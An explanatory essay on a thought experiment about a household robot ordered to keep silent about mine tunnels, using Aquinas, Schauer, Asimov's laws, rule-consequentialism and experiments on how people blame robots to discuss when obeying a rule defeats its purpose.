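# When a robot's obedience to a rule defeats the purpose of the rule

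## What is the dilemma of the robot ordered to keep silent?

The robot ordered to keep silent is a thought experiment in which a robot that must obey is told to say nothing, then finds that a person will die unless it speaks. It is a version of a very old human problem, in which someone follows a law to the letter and so causes the harm the lawmaker wanted to prevent. A human servant might disobey and accept the punishment, or later pretend that she never heard the order. Because the robot must obey, the people who build and command it have to decide in advance what happens when an order turns out badly.

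Suppose a governor rules a walled town with old mine tunnels underneath it. The governor tells the household robot, "Say nothing to anyone about the tunnels," gives no reason, and leaves on a journey. That night the robot sees a man with a lantern at the mouth of a tunnel. Ten paces in, thin boards cover a deep shaft that the robot knows about but the man does not. The robot is too far away to grab him. A shouted warning would save him, but any useful warning would break the order, and the robot cannot reach the governor.

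Much depends on why the governor wanted silence, which the story doesn't explain. There are at least three possible reasons, and the order, the man and the shaft are the same in each case.

In **Version A**, the governor wants to keep people alive. Whenever someone mentions the tunnels, a few of the town's young people go looking for them, and two fell last year, so silence is a sensible precaution. But the man with the lantern has already found the tunnel, and silence can no longer keep him away from it. Obeying the order now kills one of the people it is meant to protect. This version tests whether an agent should follow a rule when doing so defeats the rule's purpose.

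In Version B, the shaft leads to the vault where the town keeps its silver, and the governor wants nobody to know of it. The robot's silence keeps the secret, as the governor intended, but the man dies. This version tests what an agent should do when obeying an order achieves the order's purpose but results in a death.

In **Version C**, two hundred people are hiding in a side gallery from soldiers searching the town. The soldiers are near enough to hear a shout. Speaking would save one man but might give away everyone else, so the order may be right even though it looks cruel to the robot. This version tests how far an agent should trust an order when it can see the harm in obeying but not the reason for the order.

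### Orders, rules and what they are for

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the legal philosopher John Austin treated orders and rules as two kinds of command. A rule covers a class of acts, while an order, which he called an "occasional or particular" command, covers a specific act. A sovereign who commands his subjects to dress in black makes a rule, but if he commands them to wear black on one day of mourning, he gives a particular command. A rule can also apply to just one person, as when a master sets one for a single servant.

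By that test the governor's order is a rule, though only one robot heard it. It covers every mention of the tunnels, to anyone, on any day, including a night the governor never imagined. If the governor had instead stood beside the robot, pointed at the man with the lantern and said, "Don't warn him," that would have been a particular command, and it would be much harder to argue that the governor had overlooked the case.

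The letter of a rule is what its words require in a given case. Its purpose is the good it was made to secure or the harm it was made to prevent. The two usually agree, but they can conflict even in small matters. Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* gives the example of a household robot whose busy owner tells it to run the garbage disposal while spoons and knives are stuck inside. Pressing the switch would follow the letter of the order but not serve its purpose, which is presumably a working sink.

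In a conflict of obligations, an agent ought to do each of two things and can do either, but cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* takes one of its examples from Sophocles: Antigone ought to bury her brother, but she also ought to obey Creon, the ruler of her city, who has forbidden the burial. Philosophers usually call such a conflict a genuine dilemma only if neither obligation overrides the other. Plato's case of the borrowed weapon does not meet that condition. A man has promised to return a weapon, and its owner asks for it back while out of his mind. The promise matters, but protecting people from harm matters more, and the borrower can return the weapon later.

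In the silence case, the robot cannot put off either duty until later, because it cannot take back a secret it has told or warn a man who has already fallen. Whether Version B is a genuine dilemma is still open, because someone who thinks that a life plainly outweighs a vault of silver will regard it as Plato's case with higher stakes.

### Three failures that look alike

A rule can defeat its own purpose, two obligations can conflict, or someone can misunderstand what a rule requires. These cases may look identical to a bystander, because in each one someone gave an order, somebody kept quiet, and a person died. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the robot could reach the governor and explain what is happening at the tunnel.

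In Version A the governor would say, "Of course you should warn him." The robot correctly understood that the order covers the warning, but the governor doesn't want it followed here. If the robot had misunderstood the order, the governor would instead say something like, "I never told you that." In Version B the governor might well say, "Keep silent." Perfect communication does not solve that problem, because the robot must still choose between obeying a clear, informed order and helping a dying man.

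In January 1945, two United States Navy commanders in the Pacific directed ports not to report the arrival of warships, partly to reduce radio traffic and partly for security. On July 30, a Japanese submarine sank the cruiser USS *Indianapolis* on its way to Leyte in the Philippines. Lieutenant Stuart Gibson, the operations officer at the port, knew at once that the ship had not arrived on schedule. According to the Navy Department's *The Sinking of USS Indianapolis* (1946), he reasoned that since he was not to report arrivals, he was not to report non-arrivals either. The commanders had expected to hear about a missing ship but had not thought to write that down. Meanwhile, a headquarters plotting board at Leyte showed the *Indianapolis* as having arrived.

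A patrol plane found the survivors, largely by accident, on August 2. The Department of War's *Worst Navy Disaster at Sea Led to Safety Changes* reports 880 deaths, about 300 of them within minutes of the attack, so the silence at Leyte cannot account for them all. The Navy estimated that even with normal reporting, a search would probably not have begun until the morning of August 1. On that estimate, the misreading left the men in the water roughly a day longer.

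The directive covered only arrivals. Gibson extended it by analogy to non-arrivals, which no purpose of the directive required, so his silence was not a case of blind literalism. The account of what the commanders intended, however, comes from the Navy itself, after the disaster, in the same statement that announced Gibson's reprimand. The naval historian Richard Hulver (2016), in *Navy Lessons Learned from Sinking of Indianapolis*, also treats the silence as a misinterpretation, and he says the Navy responded by requiring an immediate report of any ship five hours overdue.

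A vague word can also cause misunderstanding. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, recounts a story in which a robot is ordered to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". It pulls with a robot's strength, bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism. A more precise word would have prevented that, just as an extra sentence in the Navy's directive might have prevented Gibson's mistake. Better wording could also have fixed the order in Version A, if the governor had added "unless someone is about to fall in". It helps much less in Version B, where the whole difficulty is deciding whether a life matters more than the secret. The governor has to decide that it does before writing an exception for lives in danger.

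### The easy answer under Asimov's laws

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. Isaac Asimov first stated his Three Laws of Robotics together in the story "Runaround", which appeared in March 1942, and he credited the formulation to his editor, John W. Campbell. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* gives the wording, which comes to this:

1. The First Law says that a robot "may not injure a human being", and that it also may not stand by and, "through inaction", let one come to harm.
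2. Under the Second Law it "must obey orders given it by human beings", unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. The Third Law requires it to "protect its own existence", provided that this breaks neither of the other two.

The laws are strictly ranked, so a higher law always overrides a lower one, even when little is at stake under the higher law and much under the lower. The man at the tunnel will come to harm if nobody warns him. The robot can warn him, so keeping quiet would be harmful inaction, which the First Law forbids. The governor's order therefore conflicts with the First Law, and the exception in the Second Law removes the robot's duty to obey. The robot would still have to speak if the governor had threatened to scrap it for talking, because self-preservation comes last. Clarke makes the general point that the First Law overrides the robot's role as a slave to humans, even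 when the harm would come from following a human's instructions.

This reasoning does not involve the purpose of the order. It leads to the same conclusion in versions A and B, so the robot does not need to know which version it is in.

However, the answer depends on the inaction clause. Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) is about robots that lack it. A robot with only the first half of the First Law must not push the man into the shaft, but it does not injure him by standing still. The order to keep silent therefore does not conflict with the First Law, so the robot must obey it, and the man falls.

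### What makes it hard again

The simplest change is to allow no exceptions to the governor's order. In Terry Pratchett's novel *Going Postal* (2004), golems, obedient figures of clay, have a rule much like the First Law. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports that when a character appeals to this rule, a golem adds, "Unless Ordered To Do So By Duly Constituted Authority". A governor is surely such an authority, so under the golem's rule the case again has a definite answer, but this time the robot must keep silent.

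So a ranking can settle the case either way, and something outside the ranking has to show which way is right. It may also be that no fixed ranking is right. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that neither preventing harm nor keeping a promise always prevails, since the harm may be slight and the promise very important. If the shaft were only a low step, so that the man risked no more than a twisted ankle, and the silver were a secret on which the town's defence depended, Asimov's ranking would still make the robot speak, provided a twisted ankle counts as harm.

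Version C causes a different kind of trouble, because the silence protects lives as well. If the robot keeps quiet, it allows one man to come to harm. If it shouts, it exposes two hundred people to the soldiers. The First Law forbids both, so ranking it above the Second Law doesn't help. John C. Wright (2020), in the essay *I, Robot*, describes the same conflict in an ordinary scene where a fireman runs into a burning house to save a child, and the robot must both keep him out of danger and let him reach the child. Wright, a hostile critic of Asimov's stories, goes further and argues that the wording of the laws makes obedience undesirable for the purpose they were written to serve. If he is right, the Three Laws are an example of the failure in Version A.

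Some philosophers reply that an agent who can't satisfy two equal claims under one rule is only required to satisfy one of them. That seems natural when two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one. It fits Version C less well, because the claims there are not equal. One death is nearly certain, and two hundred are possible. Comparing them requires counting people and weighing probabilities, and the First Law contains no instructions for either.

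The governor may know more than the robot. The robot knows about the man and the boards, but not why it must keep silent, so it cannot tell whether it is in Version A, B or C. Suppose it cares only about the expected number of deaths, and that a shout would doom everyone in the gallery if anyone is there. One person dies if it stays silent, while the expected number of deaths if it shouts is two hundred multiplied by the probability that people are hiding. These are equal when that probability is one in two hundred, so even a faint suspicion would favour silence. But a robot that reasoned this way could find grounds for a faint suspicion behind almost any order, and would let many people die.

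The governor knew the reason for the order but, in turn, did not know that a man would be standing at the tunnel that night. Clarke notes that under the Second Law a robot would generally be free to ask for clarification, which is how people deal with most orders that seem to have gone wrong. But the man will have taken his ten paces before the robot can get an answer.

How does a carefully made rule come to defeat its own purpose, and could its maker have foreseen this? If the robot cannot refuse, does it make sense to say that it obeys, or that it should have acted differently? Austin thought that a being too limited to conceive a law's purpose has no will for the law to work on. In Version B, does the duty to keep the secret disappear once a life is at stake, or does it remain, so that the robot does wrong whatever it does? When an order comes without a reason, how far should the recipient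 assume that there is a good one?

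## How can following a rule defeat its purpose?

Following a rule can defeat its purpose because the rule's maker usually commands something other than the purpose itself. In Version A, the governor wants nobody to die in the tunnels. He could have told the robot, "Keep people safe from the tunnels," but then the robot would have had to judge how dangerous each remark was, and perhaps he didn't trust its judgement. So he forbade any mention of the tunnels, which is easier to recognise.

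The order prevents falls by forbidding the remarks about the tunnels that usually lead to them. But silence can no longer protect the man with the lantern. Only a warning about the shaft can save him now. The governor would want him warned, but the order forbids it because the warning is a remark about the tunnels.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats every rule as a generalisation. The rule-maker picks out one property and attaches a consequence to it. In a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule, the property is being a dog, and the consequence is that someone has to take the animal away. It makes no difference whether the dog is well behaved or who owns it. The rule exists because dogs are likely to annoy the diners, but some dogs annoy nobody, and the rule doesn't cover the many other things that are annoying.

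A rule is over-inclusive if it also covers cases in which following it does not serve its purpose. It is under-inclusive if it misses cases that its purpose would cover. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives a minimum driving age of sixteen as an example of both. It keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. For the governor's order in Version A, the combinations look like this:

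| | Holding back would protect people | Holding back would not protect people |
|---|---|---|
| **The order applies** | A bored youth asks what lies under the town. Silence is what the governor wanted. | The man with the lantern needs a warning. This is Version A, and the order is over-inclusive. |
| **The order does not apply** | A youth points to the old mine map, which the robot could hand over without saying a word. The order is under-inclusive. | A neighbour asks the way to the bakery. The robot may answer. |

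An over-inclusive rule doesn't always damage its own purpose. Suppose the mason who boarded over the shaft asks the robot how many tunnels there are. Refusing to answer protects nobody, since he knows the place better than anyone, but it doesn't endanger anybody either. Similarly, a restaurant that turns away a well-behaved guide dog treats the owner badly without making the dining room any noisier. Version A is worse because the robot's silence causes the kind of death the governor was trying to prevent.

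Schauer also observes that correcting an over-inclusive rule seems to take less authority than correcting an under-inclusive one, though he says the difference depends on which kind of official mistake one fears more. A waiter who admits the guide dog narrows the rule, while one who extends it to bears and pigs adds a prohibition nobody issued. Lieutenant Gibson broadened his directive at Leyte, but the robot at the tunnel would only narrow its order, so someone could permit that without also letting it invent new duties of silence.

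### Why not write down the exceptions?

An exception for anyone about to fall in would have saved the man with the lantern. But it would not help a child who has already fallen and is calling from the bottom, because the rescuers need to hear where she is. It also would not help someone asleep in a gallery that is filling with water. The governor could add exceptions for those cases too, but somebody would then think of another case they didn't cover.

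He could also write "unless speaking would save a life", which covers all of them. But that gives the robot the judgement he was trying to withhold. Schauer illustrates the same trade-off with a police officer. If she must ticket everyone driving above fifty-five miles an hour, she only has to establish their speed. If her instructions are to "ensure safe driving", she also has to decide what is safe.

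In the *Statesman*, Plato thought this was a difficulty with law in general. A visitor in the dialogue compares law to "a stubborn and ignorant man" who lets nobody act against his command or even ask a question, even if someone has thought of something better. The visitor says people and their actions vary too much for one simple rule to suit everyone for all time. Lawmakers still issue such rules, as an athletics trainer sets a whole class the same exercises, because nobody could sit beside each person all his life and tell him what to do.

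The visitor then imagines a physician who leaves written instructions for his patients before a long journey. He comes home early and finds that a change in the winds, or something else unexpected, has made a different treatment better. The visitor says it would be ridiculous for the physician to insist on the old instructions.

The governor is like that physician, except that he doesn't come home in time. Plato's preferred remedy is a wise ruler who stands above the laws, like a ship's captain who keeps his crew alive through skill, without written rules. This remedy is not much use to a robot alone at the mouth of a tunnel, because the robot has no claim to know how to govern a town.

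Aristotle offered a test that someone other than an expert ruler might apply. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he defines equity as a correction of the law where its general wording makes it fail. A lawmaker has to speak in general terms, so he lays down what is right for most cases, knowing it isn't right for all. Aristotle attributes this to the variability of human affairs and blames neither the lawmaker nor the law. He compares the right response to the flexible lead ruler some masons used, which bent to the shape of each stone. When an exception turns up, Aristotle says the law should then be corrected as the lawmaker would correct it if he were present, and as he would have written it had he thought of the case.

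Lawmakers leave some gaps by oversight and others on purpose. In the *Rhetoric*, reprinted in *The Complete Aristotle*, Aristotle gives the example of a law about wounding, and says a lifetime would be too short to list every kind and size of weapon someone might use.

The rule the governor would have written in advance usually matches what he would do at the tunnel, but it can differ. He might shout a warning himself without hesitation and still refuse to write an exception for the robot, because he fears it would use the exception too freely. So the lack of a written exception is poor evidence that he wants this man left to fall.

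### Aquinas and the city gates

The theologian Thomas Aquinas says who is entitled to make the correction, which Aristotle does not do in that chapter. In *Summa Theologiae*, written in the thirteenth century, Aquinas imagines a besieged city where the law requires the gates to stay closed. This is usually good for the city, but one day the enemy is chasing some citizens on whom the city's survival depends. Aquinas says people should then open the gates despite the letter of the law, because the lawmaker's aim was the common welfare. He thinks a law gets its power to bind from that aim and does not bind where it fails to serve it.

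Aquinas attached several conditions to this, and they are stricter than the example suggests.

For Aquinas, an exception requires that following the letter of the law would harm the common welfare. The citizens outside the gates mattered to the whole city, whereas the man with the lantern may matter only to his family. Still, in an earlier article of the same discussion, translated in *The Force of Human Law*, Aquinas says that the common good is made up of many things and that the law has to take many persons into account. In Version A, the good the governor wanted was that people in the town stay alive, so the man's death would be a loss of that good. Aquinas also accepts that a part may have to suffer to save the whole, but here the rest of the town gains nothing from the man's death.

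The danger must be too sudden for anyone to consult a person in authority. If there is time to ask, only the ruler may decide what is good for the city and grant an exemption. The robot easily meets this condition, since ten paces take a few seconds and the governor is away. If the man had come to the house that morning to borrow the lantern and explained where he was going while the governor was still home, the robot would have had to ask, however sure it was of the answer.

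Suppose instead that the robot sent a messenger at noon and had no reply by dusk. Aquinas doesn't discuss a case like that, but his reason for the exception, that "necessity is not subject to the law", seems to apply once the man would die if the robot waited any longer.

The harm must also be so evident that the lawmaker obviously intended something else. Anyone in doubt should either follow the letter or consult those in charge. Of Aquinas's conditions, the robot is most likely to fail this one, because it can see that the man will fall but doesn't know why the governor wanted silence. Aquinas could infer the lawmaker's intention from the harm because he assumed that laws aim at the common welfare. A robot that assumes the same about its governor can infer that he didn't mean this man to die. But if it has some reason to suspect that people are hiding in the side gallery, as in Version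 C, it can no longer safely infer this. It is then in doubt and has nobody to consult, so by Aquinas's rule it must keep silent.

The besieged city is a little like Version C. The enemy is close behind the fleeing citizens and might get in with them, so whoever opens the gates has to judge how much time there is. Aquinas treats the right answer as obvious, but it is obvious only if the enemy is far enough behind.

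He also considers the objection that someone who sets the letter of the law aside is judging the law, which is not a subject's place. He replies that such a person judges only the particular case. A robot that shouts to the man need not conclude that the order was foolish, and can obey it again the next morning when a bored youth asks what lies under the town.

### Rule worship

Some moral philosophers have nevertheless argued that people should follow a good rule even when breaking it would do more good. They hold that people should choose rules by their consequences and then judge acts by those rules. Philosophers now call this position rule-consequentialism or, in the version J. J. C. Smart attacked, rule-utilitarianism. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) considers a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. He accepts that it is an excellent guide for anyone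 who is short of time or likely to be biased. But he calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to obey the rule after working out the consequences, with good reason to trust the calculation, and knowing that breaking the rule would give better results in this case.

He illustrates this with a nautical almanac, the book of tables sailors used to work out their position. Suppose the tables were right only 99% of the time, while a long direct calculation was always right. It would be sensible for a navigator in a hurry to use the tables, but absurd to do the calculation, find that it disagreed with the tables, and steer by the tables anyway.

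Smart concedes that the answer changes if the navigator is likely to make slips. Suppose he works out ten thousand positions, the tables are wrong for 1% of them, and his errors are independent of errors in the tables. If he slips in 5% of his calculations, there will be about 495 occasions when he is wrong and the tables are right, and 95 when he is right and the tables are wrong. When the two disagree, he should trust the tables. If he slips only once in a thousand calculations, the figures are about 10 and 100, and he should trust himself. So he needs to know whether the tables fail more often than he does, not just that they sometimes fail.

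The robot can see the man and knows where the boards are, so it is unlikely to be wrong about the fall. But its idea of why the governor wanted silence may be little better than a guess. Smart's charge would therefore be fair against someone who defends silence in a case known to be Version A, but it is much weaker if the robot only suspects that it is in one.

Smart and Aquinas also draw different conclusions from a lack of time, but they mean different kinds of time. For Smart, having no time to reason counts in favor of following the rule, while for Aquinas, having no time to consult a superior is part of what permits departing from the rule's wording. A fast machine could easily have enough time to reason but none to consult a superior, which is unusual for a human servant.

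Brad Hooker, a leading defender of rule-consequentialism, answers the charge of rule worship in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*. He says the best code would include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules to do it. A person who follows the whole code will therefore not allow a disaster in order to obey a lesser rule. Hooker credits this answer to the philosopher Richard Brandt.

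Hooker's rule allows breaking other rules only when very much more is at stake, so it doesn't permit a lie or a theft for a slightly better result. Without that limit, the other rules would seem pointless, since one could break them whenever that did more good. Smart had already argued that adding a rule to "act optimifically", meaning to do whatever has the best results, would make the theory equivalent to his own. If the shaft at the tunnel were only a low step and the man risked a twisted ankle, Smart would have the robot speak as long as speaking did any good on balance, while Hooker's code would presumably have it keep quiet.

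Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, argues that whether one death counts as a disaster depends on the rule one would have to break. Saving a life justifies breaking a promise, but not cutting off another person's legs. She notes that Hooker thinks a single death is enough to justify a soldier in deserting his post. If he is right, it would seem to justify a household robot in mentioning a tunnel too.

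Woollard accepts that the boundary is vague. In a puzzle she discusses from the philosopher Leonard Kahn, a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless a man tells a lie. The puzzle is at what number this would stop being a disaster if the Londoners were removed one at a time. Woollard thinks that even one tortured Londoner would normally justify the lie. For harder choices, such as cutting off someone's finger, she doubts that the best code would contain an exact number, because people would struggle to learn a separate figure for every rule and to believe that one victim more or less made a huge moral difference.

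Hooker gives similar reasons for keeping exceptions few in general. A long list would be hard to teach, would tempt people to find an exception that suited them, and would leave others unsure what to expect. The first two reasons carry less weight for a robot. Its makers might be able to install a long list as easily as a short one, and it may have no selfish interest in finding an exception. But other people still need to know what it will do, and that need may be greater with a machine in the house.

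### Good rules and bad obedience

The silence order can still be a good order. Suppose it prevents two deaths a year, but once in ten years it stops the robot from giving a warning that would have saved someone. Over the decade it saves twenty people and leads to one death. That is a good reason to have the order, and Aristotle would say that the governor was right to issue it. Aquinas adds that a separate rule for every act would be useless, because the point of a rule is to cover many acts. In a review of Schauer's book, the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew reports that he doesn't regard over-inclusive rules as defective either.

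But the twenty people are no reason to let the man fall. Warning him would endanger them only if he survived and told the whole town about the tunnels, and in Version A the governor would surely accept that risk. Good reasons for having a rule don't necessarily justify obeying it every time.

On Schauer's account, an order is only a rule of thumb if the robot departs from it whenever it judges that doing so would better serve the order's purpose. He counts a generalisation as a rule only if people treat its wording as a reason to act even where it fits its purpose badly. He defends demanding obedience in some such cases, partly because people who are free to correct a rule's mistakes will make mistakes of their own.

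He also describes a middle position, in which an official follows the rule unless there is a reason "of great strength" against it. The official takes a quick look at each case and departs from the rule only if something serious is plainly wrong. Aquinas's conditions would have much the same effect. The robot would stay silent in nearly every conversation, including some in which silence did no good, but would speak at the mouth of the tunnel.

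In Version B, the argument from self-defeat gives the robot no reason to speak, because staying silent serves the order's purpose. Hooker's rule against disasters would probably still require the robot to speak, because a life matters more than a secret.

One could try to save the argument by asking why the governor wants the secret kept. Perhaps the silver pays for grain in bad years, so the secret itself helps keep people alive, and letting a man die for it begins to look self-defeating after all. Schauer points out that a purpose often has a deeper purpose behind it, and that someone who keeps looking for deeper purposes may end up weighing everything that matters. By then the robot is deciding what would be best overall, which is governing in the governor's place rather than correcting his order. Even then the answer is uncertain, because if the silver really would feed the town through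 a famine, keeping the secret might protect more lives than the warning would save.

If the silver is the governor's private hoard, Aquinas would object to the order's purpose, even though obeying the order would achieve it. He holds that burdens a ruler imposes for his own greed or glory, rather than for the common welfare, are unjust and do not bind in conscience, except perhaps to avoid scandal or unrest.

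## Does it matter that the robot has no will of its own?

Aquinas wrote his exception for people who can use it. The citizens at the gates can lift the bar, whether or not they are right to, but the robot can't because its makers built it to do whatever the governor says. So perhaps the trouble comes from will-less obedience, in which an agent cannot refuse and does not ask what the rule is for. If so, the remedy would be to build an agent that can refuse.

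### Orders that nobody could disobey

In *I, Robot*, Wright argues that a robot with no will of its own does not obey at all, because "no one can obey an order he cannot disobey". He compares the robot to a pack of cards. A dealer who shuffles the pack puts the cards in a new sequence, but he doesn't command them to rearrange themselves, and they don't decide which comes up next.

Wright also asks what would hold the laws in place. A robot that can think could read its own manual, find the part that makes it obey and remove it. If the robot would never want to remove the part, he says, it doesn't need the part. That last step looks wrong, because the part itself may be what keeps the robot from wanting to remove it, just as a calming drug may take away a man's urge to stop taking it.

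His main complaint is that engineers who want such a robot want a contradiction, because ranking human safety above obedience is a moral judgement and a machine without free will cannot make one. His examples do show how much the Three Laws leave to judgement. A bank robber and a man rushing his pregnant wife to the hospital could both order a robot taxi to run a red light, in exactly the same words. A burglar tells a robot doorman to unlock the building, which directly harms nobody, so under the Second Law the doorman has to let him in.

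These cases support Wright's claim that obeying the laws would defeat their aim, but they don't show that the lack of a will is the cause. A human doorman who followed only the Three Laws would also let the burglar in. Much of Wright's remedy is to redraft the laws. He would forbid murder in the legal sense of unlawful killing without justification or excuse, and he would require obedience only to lawful orders from a superior. A robot with those rules could turn the burglar away without gaining any free will.

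Even if Wright is correct about the word "obey", the man with the lantern still falls. We would have to say that the governor had fitted a lock that doesn't open in an emergency, rather than that he had a servant who obeyed too well.

Kant draws a more useful distinction in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, also known as the *Groundwork*). Everything in nature works according to laws, he writes, but only rational beings can act "according to the conception of laws". He calls this capacity a will. A man falling down a shaft moves according to the law of gravity whether or not he has heard of it, while a woman who keeps a promise because she thinks promises bind her is acting on her idea of a law.

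The robot might resemble either of them. Its makers could have fitted a filter that cuts off its voice whenever it is about to mention the tunnels. It would then conform to the order roughly as the falling man conforms to gravity. Or the robot could store the order as a sentence, recognize that "Stop, there's a shaft!" is a remark about the tunnels, and keep quiet for that reason. Kant holds that working out an act from a rule takes reason, but he would probably still deny that this robot has a will, because it represents the governor's rule but has no grounds of its own for adopting it.

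Kant's next step is a problem for Wright. Kant imagines a being whose reason infallibly determines its will, so that it chooses only what it recognises as good. This being could not choose wrongly, yet Kant says it has a will. So on his account, an agent's inability to disobey does not show that it lacks a will. It matters whether the agent complies because it sees a reason to, and the silent robot sees none beyond the order itself.

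### Obedience as if by a corpse

Some people have tried to obey this way on purpose. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits in the sixteenth century, wrote in the order's *Constitutions* that a member should let his superior direct him as if he were a corpse (*perinde ac cadaver*), which others can carry anywhere, or an old man's walking stick. But a Jesuit chooses to join and keeps choosing to obey, so he passes Wright's test. Ignatius also made an exception for commands that involve sin, so a Jesuit at the tunnel would have to call out if he thought it a sin to let a man die by staying silent.

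Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, used the same image with no such exception. Hannah Arendt reports in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her account of his trial, that he spoke of his *Kadavergehorsam*, the obedience of a corpse. He also claimed to have lived by Kant's idea of duty. Arendt objects that Kant's moral philosophy depends on a person's own judgement and so rules out blind obedience.

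By her account, Eichmann wasn't much like a corpse either. Late in the war Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wanted the deportations from Hungary stopped, and Eichmann worked against him because he took Hitler's wishes to be the real law. So he could resist an order and act on what he thought was the regime's purpose. But an agent that follows the purpose of its orders does only as much good as that purpose allows, and this didn't help his victims because the regime's purpose was murder.

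### Taking away one thing at a time

An agent that goes wrong in Version A, where the order exists to keep people alive, may lack any of three things. It may lack a will, meaning that it cannot refuse an order. It may lack understanding, because it doesn't know what the order is for or can't tell that obeying it in this case defeats that purpose. Or it may lack permission to act on what it understands. Austin did not distinguish will from understanding in his remark about beings too limited to conceive a law's purpose. But an agent can have one without the other, so it helps to remove one of the three at a time.

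This robot lacks only a will of its own, so it cannot refuse the governor anything. But the governor has explained why he wants silence, and has told the robot to follow his orders only as far as they serve their purpose. When the robot sees the man, it works out that silence can no longer keep him away from the tunnel, and shouts. The robot saves the man while still obeying the governor.

Wright might say that a robot which can work this out is making a moral judgement, so it must have a will after all. That seems mistaken in Version A, because the governor has already settled that lives matter. The robot only has to answer the factual questions of whether the man will fall and whether a shout would stop him. Wright's reply is stronger in Version B, where somebody has to weigh a secret against a life, but even there the governor could do the weighing in advance and tell the robot the result.

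The roboticist Alan Winfield has built a simple robot that predicts when a stand-in for a human is heading for a hole and moves to block the stand-in's path. Elektor, an electronics magazine, asked him whether the robot could count as ethical when it made no moral judgements of its own. He replied that "being programmed to behave ethically does not mean you are not ethical", though he agreed that his robots, unlike people, cannot choose how to behave. Someone who doubts that "ethical" is the right word can still accept that the robot protects what its rule is meant to protect.

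The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn distinguishes autonomy in Kant's sense, which means setting one's own ends, from autonomy in the technical sense, which means operating without outside intervention, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. The robot at the tunnel needs only technical autonomy because the governor, though away, has already supplied the end.

**Only understanding is missing.** Suppose a human servant can refuse orders, and her master lets her break any order that defeats its own purpose, but he has never told her why he wants silence. She may shout from pity and save the man, but then she would also have shouted in Version C, with two hundred people hiding in the gallery. Or she may assume that the governor had a good reason, and let the man fall. Her permission is of little use because she doesn't know the order's purpose.

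Free people often follow the letter of a rule blindly in this way. The waiter is free to let in a well-behaved guide dog, but he turns it away because the sign says "No dogs" and he hasn't asked why the sign is there.

This servant lacks only permission to break the order. She knows that it is meant to keep people alive and can see that it is about to kill someone, but the governor has told her to make no exceptions, whatever she thinks he would want. She can still shout and take the punishment. Whether she does will depend on her courage and on how much weight she gives to the governor's authority. If a robot without a will had the same knowledge and instructions, the man would certainly die.

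So a will does matter, but in Version A it matters mainly when permission is missing, because it lets a servant defy a disastrous order anyway. It also lets a servant defy a wise order out of laziness or spite. The governor could have given the robot understanding and permission in a couple of sentences. He gave it neither, although it was the only member of his household that couldn't make up for the lack.

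Other people might accept a machine with that kind of permission. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes earlier research in which people accepted both human and machine nurses disobeying orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. They also accepted a human's decision to medicate someone by force, but not a machine's. Shouting a warning is more like the disobedience they accepted, because it forces nothing on the man. However, they were judging imaginary hospitals, and people might be less comfortable with a robot in their own house.

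### Who gets the blame for standing by

If the robot keeps quiet and the man dies, it may seem odd to blame the robot. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) distinguishes blame from norm judgements. A norm judgement concerns what an agent may or should do, and assumes only that the agent can follow the norm. Blame assumes more, for instance that the agent could have weighed its reasons and chosen differently. So one can say that household robots should warn people in danger, and build them accordingly, without blaming this one for its silence.

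Ordinary people seem to make the same distinction. In one experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, fewer than 5% of the people judging a robot objected to treating it as a moral agent when they explained what was permissible for it to do, but about 18% objected when they explained how much blame it deserved.

Most participants blame robots, but differently from how they blame humans. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) made the first such comparison, in two online experiments with 316 people, and *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added three more experiments. Participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners in a coal mine. A repairman or a repair robot could switch it onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner but spare the four. Each participant read about one agent and one decision, then rated the agent's blame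 on a slider from none at all to the most possible.

The table below shows average blame in four of the experiments. The robot in the first two rows looked like a machine in the picture participants saw.

| Experiment | Human who acted | Human who stood by | Robot that acted | Robot that stood by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, experiment 1, neutral wording | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
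| Malle and Scheutz, experiment 3, with pictures | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, experiment 1, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, experiment 2, Japan and US | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

Malle and Scheutz concluded that people blame humans more for acting and robots more for not acting. Their evidence is mixed. In the first experiment, with 633 participants, the pattern disappeared when the wording emphasised the single miner who would die. It did not appear in the second, with 941, where people blamed every kind of agent more for acting. It returned in the third, with 423, but fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance when participants saw pictures. It also seemed to depend on the robot's appearance. When the picture showed a humanlike robot, people distributed blame much as they did for the repairman, even though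 the story was identical.

The later experiments support the narrower claim that people blame a robot more than a human for standing by. In both studies by Komatsu and colleagues, people blamed the robot more for acting than for standing by, just as they did the human. In the second study, the robot that stood by got about nine points more blame than the human who did the same across the two countries, though the American sample alone did not show this difference reliably. The difference was nearly 17 points in both countries among people who had said that acting was permissible and then read that the agent held back.

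Komatsu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people find it easier to imagine, and so to justify, a human's decision not to act. Most of us can picture failing to bring ourselves to pull the switch. If that is the reason, people are excusing the human for a weakness of will, and that excuse doesn't apply to a robot without a will.

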